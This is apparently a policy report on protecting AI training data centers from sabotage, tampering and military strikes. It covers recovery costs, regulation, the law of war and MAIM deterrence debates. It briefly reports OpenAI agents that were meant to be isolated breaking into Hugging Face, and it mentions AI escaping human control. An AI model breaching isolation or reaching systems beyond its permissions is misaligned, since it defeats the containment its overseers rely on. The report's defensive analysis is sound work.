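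To find the last good checkpoint among 30 daily copies, engineers can test the middle one, rule out the half that can't contain it, and repeat with the rest. Five tests are enough if every copy after the tampering is bad and the test reliably recognizes a bad copy. There may be no such test for a backdoor with an unknown trigger, in which case the lab would have to rely on its access logs to date the intrusion.

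Returning to an old checkpoint can be expensive. If the lab discovered that someone had altered its training code two weeks earlier, it would have to repeat about $50 million of computing. It would also need clean copies of the code and the data list from before the change, since restarting with the altered code would corrupt the model again.

### Replacing a destroyed hall

Suppose a drone destroys one hall in a cluster like Meta's, which holds about 4,150 accelerators per hall. If a local checkpoint survives, the run loses at most 19 minutes of work. But if the hall stays closed for 40 weeks, the company loses about $84 million of computing at $3 per accelerator per hour, in addition to the cost of the hall.

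Linesight's *Supply chain*, a 2026 survey by the construction consultancy, and McKinsey's *The $7 trillion data center build-out* give waiting times for new equipment in North America. For transformers, POWER's *Transformers in 2026* cites a 2025 survey by the research firm Wood Mackenzie, and pv magazine's *U.S. transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026) cites PwC analysts. For accelerators, eTeknix's *New NVIDIA B300 Chip Orders Face Up to 40-Week Delays* cites a Taiwanese newspaper's report.

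| Equipment | Wait for a new order | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Large power transformer | 128 weeks on average | POWER |
| The highest-capacity transformers | Up to four years | pv magazine |
| Large generator | 100 to 105 weeks | Linesight |
| Switchgear | Low 30s to 40 weeks for most | Linesight |
| Medium-voltage switchgear | Up to 80 weeks | McKinsey |
| Cooling plant | About 26 to 40 weeks | Linesight |
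| Nvidia B300 accelerators | 26 to 40 weeks | eTeknix |
| Nvidia GB300 systems | 14 to 26 weeks | eTeknix |

Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives a rough estimate of more than 12 months' wait for most power transformers and more than 24 months for the largest. Some brokers told POWER magazine that there is no real shortage and that buyers' own purchasing practices cause the delays. If they are right, an operator willing to look beyond its usual suppliers might get a transformer much sooner.

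The operator can order all replacement equipment on the same day, so the earliest possible reopening depends on the item that takes longest to arrive. If switchgear, cooling and accelerators each take 40 weeks and a transformer takes 128, having a spare transformer brings that date forward by 88 weeks, while having only spare switchgear doesn't change it. Construction and testing add more time, although crews can do some of this work while they wait for deliveries.

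An attack during a wider war could make the delays longer. Tuddenham (2026), in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*, reports a Johns Hopkins University forecast that the United States will be almost 15 percent short of transformers by 2030 if demand stays high. A severe trade disruption would raise the shortfall to about 25 percent. These percentages are uncertain because manufacturers often keep their factory output secret. *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (Yao and Dvorkin, 2026), the study behind the forecast, instead uses the supply of copper, steel and other materials as a stand-in for output. The dependence on imports is well established.

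A rich AI company might still get replacement equipment quickly. Dvorkin expects manufacturers to serve whoever pays the highest premium, and pv magazine reports that some buyers already reserve factory slots before choosing a site. A company with several campuses under construction could also move equipment from one of them to the damaged site.

### What spares cost

A spare transformer is cheap compared with an idle cluster. According to Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection*, the average price of a 211 MVA transformer of the kind power plants use rose from $1.9 million in 2019 to almost $3 million in 2024. A unit that size could carry roughly 200 MW. A data center's transformer may cost more, and the operator also has to pay for storage and transport, but the 2024 average is less than the $3.6 million the lab pays for one day of accelerators.

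A spare transformer may not fit, because manufacturers usually build large transformers to order. Yao and Dvorkin describe the industry as only weakly standardized. An operator that uses the same design at several campuses could keep one or two spares for all of them. It makes sense to store the spares away from the transformers they would replace, since the gunfire at Metcalf damaged most of the transformers in the yard.

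Spare accelerators are expensive. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* gives an international price of about $600,000 for a B300 rack. Assuming this means a server with eight accelerators, a 1 percent reserve for a cluster of 50,000 would cost about $37 million and a complete second set about $3.8 billion. The small reserve is worth having for everyday failures, but newer chips would soon outperform an idle second set.

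Renting replacements after an attack would also be expensive, if enough were available. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that customers renewing rentals of Nvidia's older Hopper accelerators have agreed to pay up to twice the original rate, and that B300 rental rates have risen by more than 60 percent since the chip was introduced. Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs to cover a temporary shortage, according to the newsletter *Sold Out* (aicentral, 2026). That is about $11.50 per GPU per hour, though the price may include other services. At that rate, 50,000 GPUs would cost nearly four times what the lab pays now.

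### How MiroHost and Amazon's customers recovered

The best way to protect a service is to have working capacity elsewhere before an attack. MiroHost's reserve abroad protected about 19 in 20 customers, but it was expensive. Olshansky told Stokel-Walker that the company had in effect doubled its computing capacity to prepare for an attack.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) said that most of its UAE customers had resumed operations in other regions by restoring backups or copying data that was still accessible, Tom's Hardware reports. According to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026), AWS said it had exhausted every option for restoring what customers had not moved out of Bahrain in time.

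Doug Madory of the security company Infoblox told Stokel-Walker that cloud providers offer ways to spread work across distant regions, but many customers don't use them because of the extra cost and complexity. The Gulf customers who had to copy their data after the first strike were lucky that Iran left them several weeks to do it.

### Why a training run is harder to move

A hosting company can move its websites one at a time to whatever servers are free, in several countries if necessary. Each website needs only a small part of the total capacity, and most don't depend on each other. If the company finds room for only half of them, it can still bring those back online for its customers.

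A synchronous training run needs tens of thousands of accelerators at once, with a fast network between them and enough power and cooling. A six-month run restarted on only 5 percent of its accelerators would take about ten years, assuming the model fitted on them at all. The checkpoint might arrive within hours but sit unused for months. Buying chips would not be enough. IT Masters Mag's *Nvidia Q3 2027* reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, also named land, power and buildings as critical limits on new data centers.

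The most practical reserve is a cluster that already does less urgent work. A company with several large clusters could stop research experiments or reduce its service to customers, then give the freed accelerators to the interrupted run. A lab that rents its accelerators could pay its provider for the right to displace other jobs in an emergency. Either arrangement needs a rehearsal, because a different network or generation of chips may require changes to the training software.

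### One large site or several small ones

Suppose each site has a 2 percent chance per year of an attack that disables it, and the attacks are independent. A company with all its capacity at one site has a 2 percent chance per year of losing all of it. If the company spreads the same capacity evenly over four sites, it has a 7.8 percent chance of losing at least one, but each site holds only a quarter of the capacity. The expected loss is the same in both cases.

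The benefit of dispersal depends on how the company trains. If a run needs all four sites, dispersal makes an interruption almost four times as likely. If the run can continue without a missing site, as some low-communication methods allow, an attack on one site only slows it. Smaller sites can also do research or serve customers independently. However, Mint points out that small, scattered facilities can't replace the large clusters that advanced training requires.

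Attacks in a war are also correlated. Drones hit two of Amazon's three UAE zones on the same morning and three of Yandex's five large data centers within four nights. Having several sites gives the most protection when they are too far apart for the same weapons to reach them all, or when they are in countries that the attacker doesn't want to fight.

More sites also mean more to guard. Four square campuses with the same total area as one large square have twice the boundary, and each needs its own guards, drone defenses, substation and links to the others. The largest possible loss from a single strike falls from 100 to 50 percent of capacity when one site becomes two, but only from 25 to 12.5 percent when four become eight, which adds four more sites to protect.

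## Critical infrastructure law, standards and who pays

A government that wants better protection for training clusters can order companies to provide it, reward those that do, or pay for some of it. Governments often start by designating an industry as critical infrastructure, meaning its loss would seriously harm the country.

Designating an industry as critical infrastructure usually gives it a lead government agency, which shares intelligence about threats and coordinates help in an emergency. Other laws may add duties to protect sites and report incidents. When Britain designated data centers in September 2024, the government promised a team of officials to monitor threats, priority access to the security agencies and coordination with the emergency services. Designation doesn't supply guards or air defense, and the power to stop a drone comes from separate laws.

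### Whether the rules reach a site that only trains models

Many rules cover companies that provide a service to the public, but a training cluster may have no customers outside the lab that uses it.

| Place | Position in early December 2026 | Does it reach a training-only site? |
|---|---|---|
| US | No separate sector for AI data centers; a reporting rule awaits White House approval | Probably, if a large technology company owns it |
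| UK | Designated in 2024; the bill that adds duties doesn't appear to have become law | Yes, under the bill, from 10 MW |
| EU | The NIS2 Directive applies to data center services | Yes if the operator houses other companies' computers, generally no if a lab runs its own building |

The United States recognizes 16 critical infrastructure sectors. The American Security Project argues that because AI data centers aren't one of them, no federal agency is responsible for leading the response to an attack. This slightly overstates the gap, because many data centers already belong to the information technology sector, which CISA leads. But CISA has done little in that role. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reports that a government shutdown halted CISA's study of how data center failures could spread to sectors such as health care.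 Owners still largely decide how well to protect their sites.

Federal rules that already apply to data centers deal mostly with risks other than sabotage. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) lists reviews of foreign investment, limits on foreign access to sensitive data, and export controls on chips, none of which requires a data center to have a fence or a second power line.

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would regulate data centers with at least 1 MW of IT load, or 10 MW if a company uses the site only for its own computing. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would enforce the rules, which also cover a site's power, cooling and physical security systems (Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*). The bill had reached its report stage in the House of Lords by September (Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*). The government proposed an amendment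 on AI cyber incidents on October 19 (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). ITPro's *Government slammed for ‘complacent’ cyber resilience stance* still described it as a bill in mid-November. British data centers have therefore had the benefits of critical infrastructure designation for two years without most of the duties.

Mondaq's *The UK Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* describes the British plan as mirroring the EU's NIS2 Directive, but the two treat private training sites differently. The introduction to NIS2 excludes data centers that companies own and operate for their own use. A lab that trained in its own building could therefore fall outside NIS2, while a company that rented out space to the lab in an identical building would be covered.

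The EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive does little to close that gap. It required member states to identify their critical organizations by July 2026, but it exempts digital infrastructure from its main resilience duties and leaves those mostly to NIS2. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU to adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyber threats, whoever owns the building.

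Singapore's parliament passed a law with a simpler test on October 7. It requires licenses for data centers that use at least 10 MW or earn at least S$100 million a year from users in Singapore. The power threshold would cover a large training cluster even if it had no customers. According to The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules*, about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centers will need a license, and the rules address physical security and recovery from fires, floods and power cuts.

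### When a company must report an attack

Only federal civilian agencies currently have to report cyber incidents to CISA, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will extend this duty to private companies once CISA finishes the rule that implements the act. CISA sent the rule to the White House on October 1, and it was still under review on November 11 (MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026)). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that the rule will take effect in early 2027.

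Companies would have 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The proposed rule generally covers companies in the 16 sectors that are too large to count as small businesses. CISA estimates that more than 300,000 organizations would be covered, but Mondaq's *Scope Issues For Cos. To Consider Ahead Of Cyber Rules* warns that the boundaries between sectors are unclear. A lab that only trains models might not know whether it belongs to any sector.

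The 72 hours begin when the company reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, so the rule would do little about an attack that goes unnoticed for weeks, as the Medicare breach did. An arson attack on a cooling plant might not be covered, because the law concerns cyber incidents.

On December 3 the British government announced that it would ban operators of critical national infrastructure from paying ransoms and require medium and large businesses to report ransomware attacks. The ban would presumably cover data centers, which are designated as critical national infrastructure. A company that can't pay needs good backups. Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026) cites experts who doubted that a ban would greatly reduce attacks, since most attackers don't choose victims by country.

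Reports of near misses could be just as useful. For example, a regulator might have wanted to know about OpenAI's security alert in June 2026, two weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The British government is considering how companies could report such events, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026).

### No finished standard for AI data centers

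A law can require "adequate" security, but an inspector needs to know what to check. IAPS, which drew on interviews with and advice from 21 experts, found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centers. It made four recommendations to Western governments:

- Write a standard in phases, starting with current best practice and working up to protection against the most capable states.
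- Pay for research that companies neglect, such as securing hardware supply chains and stopping chips from leaking secrets through their power use or radio emissions.
- Have AI companies and governments share information about incidents and near misses.
- Find out which important components come from China and move their production to more trusted places.

IAPS notes that OpenAI did not tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker had no link to a foreign government. A government with reports from several companies might have been better able to judge whether such a link existed.

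The American Security Project wants the president or Congress to make AI data centers the 17th critical infrastructure sector. CISA would lead the sector, set minimum security standards with NIST and apply CIRCIA's reporting duties to individual sites. A permanent group of agencies would map how the sites depend on water, power and communications, and test them together. The proposal would cover only the largest projects, using the threshold of more than 100 MW of new demand for AI work from a 2025 presidential order on permits. The order explicitly includes training, so a training-only cluster of that size would qualify.

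In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed a broader AI sector that would also include models and specialized hardware. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) points out that choosing a lead agency could be difficult because the Commerce and Treasury departments already have large roles in AI policy. The narrower plan seems easier to carry out because officials can measure megawatts but would argue for years about which companies belong to an AI sector. Neither plan would achieve much if CISA lacked the staff for it. A presidential designation also can't give an agency new legal powers, so binding rules would still need a basis in legislation.

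Progress since the IAPS report has been slow. NIST has the draft analysis by Guo and Tomlinson, and a nonprofit group has published the draft SL5 standard, but neither is a finished standard that a regulator could enforce. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan called for high-security data center standards for military and intelligence work, but these did not exist by June 2026, according to the American Security Project. The NSA does not appear to have published a standard for AI data centers either.

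Congress has concentrated on the military. In its defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, it directed the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys, covering insiders, suppliers and tampering. It also ordered a study, due in December 2026, of how to deter cyberattacks on defense data systems and the infrastructure behind them. Either measure could benefit commercial training sites, though neither is mainly about them.

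### Why an operator may spend too little

An operator that loses a data center bears its own loss but not the whole loss to its customers, its neighbors and the state. IAPS concludes that private companies are therefore likely to underinvest in security. Let C be the yearly cost of a safeguard, Δp the amount by which it lowers the yearly chance of a successful attack, L<sub>own</sub> the operator's loss from an attack and L<sub>others</sub> everyone else's. The safeguard pays for the operator when:

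Δp × L<sub>own</sub> > C

It pays for society as a whole when:

Δp × (L<sub>own</sub> + L<sub>others</sub>) > C

Suppose a safeguard costs $30 million a year and cuts the annual chance of an attack from 3 percent to 1 percent. If an attack would cost the operator $1 billion, the safeguard saves the operator an average of $20 million a year, so the operator won't buy it. If an attack would also cost others $2 billion, the total saving is $60 million a year, twice the cost of the safeguard. A subsidy of a little over $10 million a year would change the operator's decision, and so would having to compensate the others for their losses.

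This argument is weaker for a halted training run than for a bank's data center, because few outsiders notice when training stops and a lab that owns its cluster bears most of the loss. The argument is stronger for tampering, because a corrupted model could harm millions of people after its release, and for theft, which could help a rival state. When a cluster is rented, the cloud provider may lose only some rent while its customer loses months of work, but the two companies can settle that in their contract without government help.

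More spending doesn't guarantee safety. IAPS acknowledges that foreign attackers often breach even high-security government systems.

### Mandates, procurement, insurance and public money

A mandate covers companies that would otherwise do nothing, and it stops a careless operator from undercutting a careful one. Singapore can fine a company that breaks its rules up to S$1 million or 10 percent of its turnover in the country. Some members of parliament asked whether the rules would drive investment to neighboring countries. That concern is fair for AI training, which can be done almost anywhere with enough power.

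Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests basing duties on the amount of computing used in a training run instead of on the building that houses it. Above a threshold such as 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, a company would have to tell the government how it protects the run, and the rules could grow stricter as models improve. Governments could deny large numbers of advanced chips to companies that refused. This approach suits training-only sites, but Belfield concedes that the case for it would weaken if better algorithms or distributed training reduced the need for huge concentrations of chips.

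Governments can also set conditions as customers. Cloud services that US agencies use must already meet federal security rules, but those rules don't cover a company that sells nothing to the government. An agency could extend them by buying only models trained on clusters that meet a standard. That would influence the large labs that want government contracts but have little effect on the rest.

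Insurers can charge less for a well-protected site if they can measure the protection, which is one reason IAPS wants a standard. However, insurance works poorly against attacks by states. WilmerHale advises owners to check how their policies treat war, state-backed cyberattacks and physical damage from hacking, and what proof of the attacker's identity an exclusion requires. After the NotPetya malware attack of 2017, which the US government blamed on Russia, the drug company Merck claimed losses of about $1.4 billion, and its insurers said a war exclusion applied. Merck spent years in court and won in two courts before the parties settled. Insurance also usually covers the operator's own loss, leaving much of the loss to others uncovered.

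Public money makes the most sense for things that protect many companies at once, such as threat intelligence and research on secure chips. It is harder to justify for guards and fences at a site whose owner can afford them. Voters may see such spending as a gift to some of the world's richest companies, and Congress may also resist it, judging by the dispute over electricity costs. In September the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill that would direct state regulators to consider making data centers above 100 MW pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need, though the bill stalled in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026)).

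It is probably fairest for companies to pay for a required minimum of security at every large site, and for the state to pay for intelligence and for defenses that only it may operate. Responsibility is harder to assign for sites abroad because, as the American Security Project points out, no legal framework defines what protection the US government owes to American-linked data centers there, or who is liable if an attack shuts them down.

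### Delay and secrecy

Developers worry that new security rules would slow construction. IAPS argues that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, so rules introduced after construction could be expensive to meet. Getting power is often a bigger obstacle than security rules. American Security Project cites an estimate that 60 percent of the data center capacity planned for 2027 was at a standstill in May 2026. A security review might add no delay if it took place while a developer was waiting for a grid connection.

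Developers can also use security as an excuse to hide a project from the people who live beside it. Some have local officials sign nondisclosure agreements. *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a bipartisan bill in Congress, the No Secrets for Data Centers Act, targets these agreements, and that Representative Greg Landsman plans to include a ban in a larger bill in 2027.

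Residents have good reason to know how much diesel a site stores, how much water and power it uses, and what to do if it catches fire. A regulator could require companies to publish this information and to keep fiber routes and control network layouts confidential, since residents don't need them. Local fire crews would need some of the confidential details.

### When a data center is a lawful target in war

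The law of war protects civilian buildings but allows attacks on military objectives. Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a building is a military objective only if it meets two conditions. Its nature, location, purpose or use must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying, capturing or disabling it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The United States and Iran signed the protocol but have not ratified it, but most governments and lawyers regard this test as binding on every state.

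A data center that processes drone video for an army probably meets both conditions, but one that trains a commercial chatbot probably doesn't, even if the army might use a later version. "Purpose" covers intended future use, but an attacker needs evidence of a real intention, since nearly any powerful model could have some military use. The case is much stronger for a data center that trains a targeting system under a defense contract. States have also long disagreed about whether industries that only fund a war are lawful targets. The US government has argued that some of them are, while most other states that have taken a position disagree. The US view would expose a profitable AI company's data centers to attack, as well as an enemy's oil wells.

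Many data centers serve both civilians and armed forces. Military use can make one a lawful target, but the attacker must still take feasible precautions and call off the attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Lawyers disagree about how far lost data and interrupted services count as civilian harm. The rule against excessive harm protects a remote training site with few staff and no public customers less than a city data center that runs hospital systems, because attacking the remote site would harm fewer civilians.

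Iran's Revolutionary Guards said the Amazon site in Bahrain hosted work for the US military. But the American Security Project reports that Iranian state media described the March strikes as a way to find out whether the sites hosted such work. If that was the real reason, the strikes were hard to justify, because an attacker has to judge whether a site does military work before firing. Russia's claim that Ukrainian data centers handled military intelligence would likewise need evidence for each building.

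Attacking even a military objective may be unlawful if the attacker has no right to use force against the country where it is located. The UN Charter allows force only in self-defense or with the Security Council's approval, so the contents of a data center's servers would not be enough to justify a strike in Bahrain or the UAE.

The protocol also requires governments to keep military objectives away from civilians and civilian property as far as they can. This gives cloud companies a reason to put military work in clearly identified buildings well away from their commercial training clusters. Separation removes the best legal argument for bombing the commercial site, though it won't stop an enemy that ignores the law.

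## Where comparisons with nuclear sites, vaults and deterrence fail

People who want better protection for training clusters often compare them with nuclear plants or bank vaults. Some strategists also hope the threat of sabotage could restrain rival AI powers, as nuclear weapons arguably did during the Cold War. These comparisons are useful up to a point, but they can lead operators or governments to protect the wrong thing.

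### Nuclear plants

After the March strikes in the Gulf, former officials, lawyers and people in the industry told Bloomberg Government that data centers might need security closer to that of nuclear plants. At an American plant, armed guards protect a series of zones, and only vetted staff may enter the inner ones unescorted. The regulator defines the attackers a plant must stop, including a disloyal employee, and runs mock attacks at least every three years. A large training campus could copy all of this. The mock attacks may be the most valuable part, because they test whether guards arrive before an intruder gets through the last door.

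US rules don't require nuclear operators to protect a plant against an enemy of the United States, so the government has to deal with foreign armed forces. A data center company that matched a nuclear plant's security would still depend on the government to stop a missile.

The comparison with nuclear sites works badly for equipment that changes quickly. A reactor can run for 60 years, and its operator reviews significant changes before making them. A training cluster may need several dozen repairs a day, firmware updates from many suppliers, and new accelerators every few years. If its operator reviewed every change the way a nuclear operator does, the cluster might lose more computing time to reviews than to sabotage. It makes more sense to reserve these reviews for equipment that changes slowly and could stop the whole site, such as switchgear and cooling controllers, and to rely on automatic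 checks like attestation for the accelerators.

A reactor's safety systems can work without any outside connection, but researchers, cloud administrators and equipment suppliers all connect to a training cluster remotely, without passing the guards at its gate.

A damaged reactor can spread radioactive material over a wide area, so American plants plan to evacuate or shelter people up to about ten miles away. A burning data center gives off toxic smoke and may spill diesel, but it creates no comparable hazard. The smaller hazard weakens the case for making the public pay for a data center's guards. It also means that data centers lack a protection nuclear power plants have in war. Additional Protocol I generally forbids attacks on these plants, even when they are military objectives, if an attack could release radiation and cause severe civilian losses.

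### Bank vaults

Scott Algeier, who runs a group through which technology companies share information about threats, told Bloomberg Government that attackers go to data centers for the data as robbers go to banks for the money. The comparison explains why attackers come, but a vault is a poor model for stopping them. A thief has to carry gold out of a vault, and its absence is obvious, but an attacker can copy a 2-terabyte model over a 10 Gbit/s link in about 27 minutes and leave the original in place.

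The vault comparison fits sabotage even less well. A bank can keep its vault locked because gold can sit idle, but a cluster has to keep running and accepting commands. A fence protects the chips but doesn't stop an intruder with an administrator's credentials from deleting checkpoints remotely.

Some bank security practices are still worth copying. A time lock keeps a vault shut until a set hour, even for someone who knows the combination, and many banks require two employees to open it. Operators can protect checkpoints in a similar way by delaying deletions and requiring a second person to approve them. A physical safe is also a good place for a spare copy of an encryption key, because the copy is small and staff seldom need it.

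Keeping everything in one strong room is a bad way to survive sabotage. Suppose each copy of a checkpoint independently has a 5 percent chance per year of being destroyed and a 1 percent chance of being stolen. Going from one copy to three cuts the chance of losing them all from 5 percent to about 0.01 percent, but raises the chance that a thief gets at least one from 1 percent to about 3 percent. Encrypting the copies removes most of this tradeoff, provided the operator stores the key separately and doesn't lose it.

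### Air gaps

A system with an air gap has no network connection to the outside. This is strong protection, since a stolen password is useless to someone who can't reach the login page. But Stuxnet got into an isolated Iranian plant, probably on a USB drive, and far more has to cross the gap into a training cluster than into a centrifuge hall, including people, software updates and training data.

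Suppose each crossing has a one in 10,000 chance of bringing in something malicious. With 20 crossings a week, the chance of at least one malicious delivery in a year is about 10 percent. With 200 a week, it is about 65 percent. The one in 10,000 figure is invented, but the comparison gives the operator a reason to count the crossings, combine deliveries where possible and inspect each one. Combining and inspecting deliveries will also delay security patches.

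An operator may also wrongly believe that a cluster is air-gapped. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be isolated, according to *What Big Tech refused to learn from Bob and Alice* in The New Indian Express. Staff should therefore test the isolation regularly instead of trusting the network diagram. Even a perfect air gap does not protect the power lines and cooling towers outside.

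### Exclusion zones on a network

An exclusion zone makes presence suspicious. Guards can see that a drone has crossed the boundary without knowing who is flying it. A network has no such boundary for an agent that uses valid credentials, because the software treats the agent as authorized. Distance doesn't provide warning time either, since a command can cross a continent in a fraction of a second.

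The nearest equivalent is segmentation, the same method that keeps an intruder in one hall's cooling controls from reaching the next. If the lab with 6,250 rented servers divided them into 25 segments with separate administrator accounts, one stolen account would reach only 250 servers. The servers in a synchronous run still have to exchange gradients, so the operator can't block all traffic between segments. The boundaries have to apply mainly to logins and management commands, and they offer no protection if one master account works in every segment.

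Decoys can restore some of the advantage of a physical zone. An operator can set up a server or account that no legitimate job uses, so anyone who touches it is suspect whatever credentials they have. Delays on destructive commands give staff time to respond, as standoff distance does at a physical site.

### How mutual sabotage is supposed to deter

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a theory of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The argument has five steps:

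1. A state that alone controlled a superintelligence could dominate every other state. If it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger.
2. Rival states know this and can't rely on a promise of peaceful use.
3. They are able to sabotage such a project, because it needs enormous data centers that are hard to hide or protect.
4. They would rather risk a conflict than be dominated, so they will sabotage a project that comes too close.
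5. Each state expects this and therefore holds back or negotiates limits.

The attacks would form an escalation ladder, from secretly degrading a training run, to open cyberattacks, to missile strikes on data centers. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* includes the energy supply among the possible targets.

Critics have questioned the first step. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that a state would still have to turn advanced AI into wealth and power, and might fail to. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, add that the leader's advantage may stay small, partly because rivals can steal its models. One of MAIM's authors replied in a comment that a lead of a few months could become huge if AI began to improve itself quickly. He also suggested that stealing a model arguably counts as sabotage under MAIM,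 since it narrows the gap.

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each nuclear power can devastate the other even after being hit first. Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make MAD work and find that MAIM lacks most of them.

| What MAD relies on | Wildeford and Delaney's view of MAIM |
|---|---|
| A nuclear attack is an unmistakable trigger | AI advances gradually, with no equivalent event |
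| States can see missiles coming | Projects may be hidden, or their abilities hard to judge |
| The victim knows who attacked | AI could imitate another country's methods |
| The means of retaliation survive a first strike | Unclear |
| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | Sabotage may fail, and a project can move or rebuild |
| Warheads don't launch themselves | AI might escape human control |
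| Both sides understand all this | Few governments think in these terms yet |

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) shouldn't be judged by the requirements of mutual assured destruction (MAD). MAD threatens retaliation, whereas MAIM threatens preemption, which they compare to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. A state that sabotages a project in advance doesn't need weapons that survive a first strike or proof of who attacked it.

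This answers two or three of the seven objections but makes others more serious. Unlike a state retaliating after an unmistakable explosion, a state that preempts has to act on an estimate of what its rival is about to do, and may attack a harmless project.

### Red lines

MAIM's best-defined red line, or trigger for sabotage, is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute whose co-founder has called for an international halt to frontier AI development, objects that this line comes very late. If a recursion took only weeks, rivals might not notice it until it was over. A state could also approach the line in small steps, none of which would justify an attack. It is also hard for a state to avoid the line while building ordinary products, because a model that gets better at programming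 will probably get better at AI research too.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. This example is less reassuring than it looks because a lab could start a recursion with no change visible from outside the building, whereas everyone would notice a national blackout.

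MIRI would move the red line much earlier, to making advanced chips or gathering large amounts of computing in data centers. An earlier line would be easier to monitor, but it would make every large training cluster a possible target, including those that train models for ordinary products.

### Visibility

Satellite images can reveal a data center's size and roughly how much power it uses, but not what it is computing. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025) argues that counting chips and buildings misses advances in algorithms. He cites DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised US officials in January 2025 even though DeepSeek had far less computing power than American labs. He adds that research is spread over many labs and that spying on them can raise tensions, partly because the same spies could steal the technology.

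Even fairly good intelligence could lead to many mistaken attacks. Suppose one large AI project in 50 is a bid for superintelligence, and a spy agency identifies 90 percent of those but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. Only about 27 percent of the flagged projects would be real bids:

(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.27

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous but consider it a problem of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They propose inspections, including ways to verify where chips are. MIRI calls a similar argument in the original proposal circular, because a state would have to threaten sabotage to get inspections but would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to start with espionage and add inspections later. That could work, but the early years would then be the most dangerous,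 because states would have the least information and no agreed rules. CNAS reports, however, that the leaders of the United States and China discussed AI in May 2026 and told officials to set up a channel for more talks.

### Escalation

A state might not dare to carry out a threat of sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

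Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an escalation ladder lets a state begin with minor sabotage and show its determination before anyone fires a missile. They expect governments to come to see a bid for superintelligence as an act of war and sabotage as self-defense. But minor sabotage can only show a state's determination if the target knows who did it. A target that mistakes the sabotage for a hardware fault gets no warning, and if it can clearly identify the rival responsible, it may retaliate. Attribution therefore matters more to MAIM than Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge.

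Repeated small attacks can also add up to a large risk of escalation. MIRI describes war games in which the American and Chinese teams routinely sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed AI development but never stopped it. If each operation had a 2 percent chance of setting off a wider conflict, 20 of them would together have a 33 percent chance. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth draws on the strategist Thomas Schelling, who imagined two enemies holding matches in a room full of gasoline. Neither would deliberately start a fire that killed them both, but each could use the risk of an accident to put pressure on the other.

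Some American analysts are already considering such attacks. CNAS wants Washington to rehearse situations in which it might act against a Chinese effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide range of tasks. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* makes this sound like a call for airstrikes, but the passages it quotes describe bombing as the last resort and the option with the greatest risk of escalation.

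### Delay, dispersal and hiding

Deterrence also depends on how completely sabotage can stop a project. Let q be the chance that it stops the project for good, V the value of success to the state, and K what the state loses by trying and failing, compared with never trying. A state that weighs only these amounts holds back when:

q > V / (V + K)

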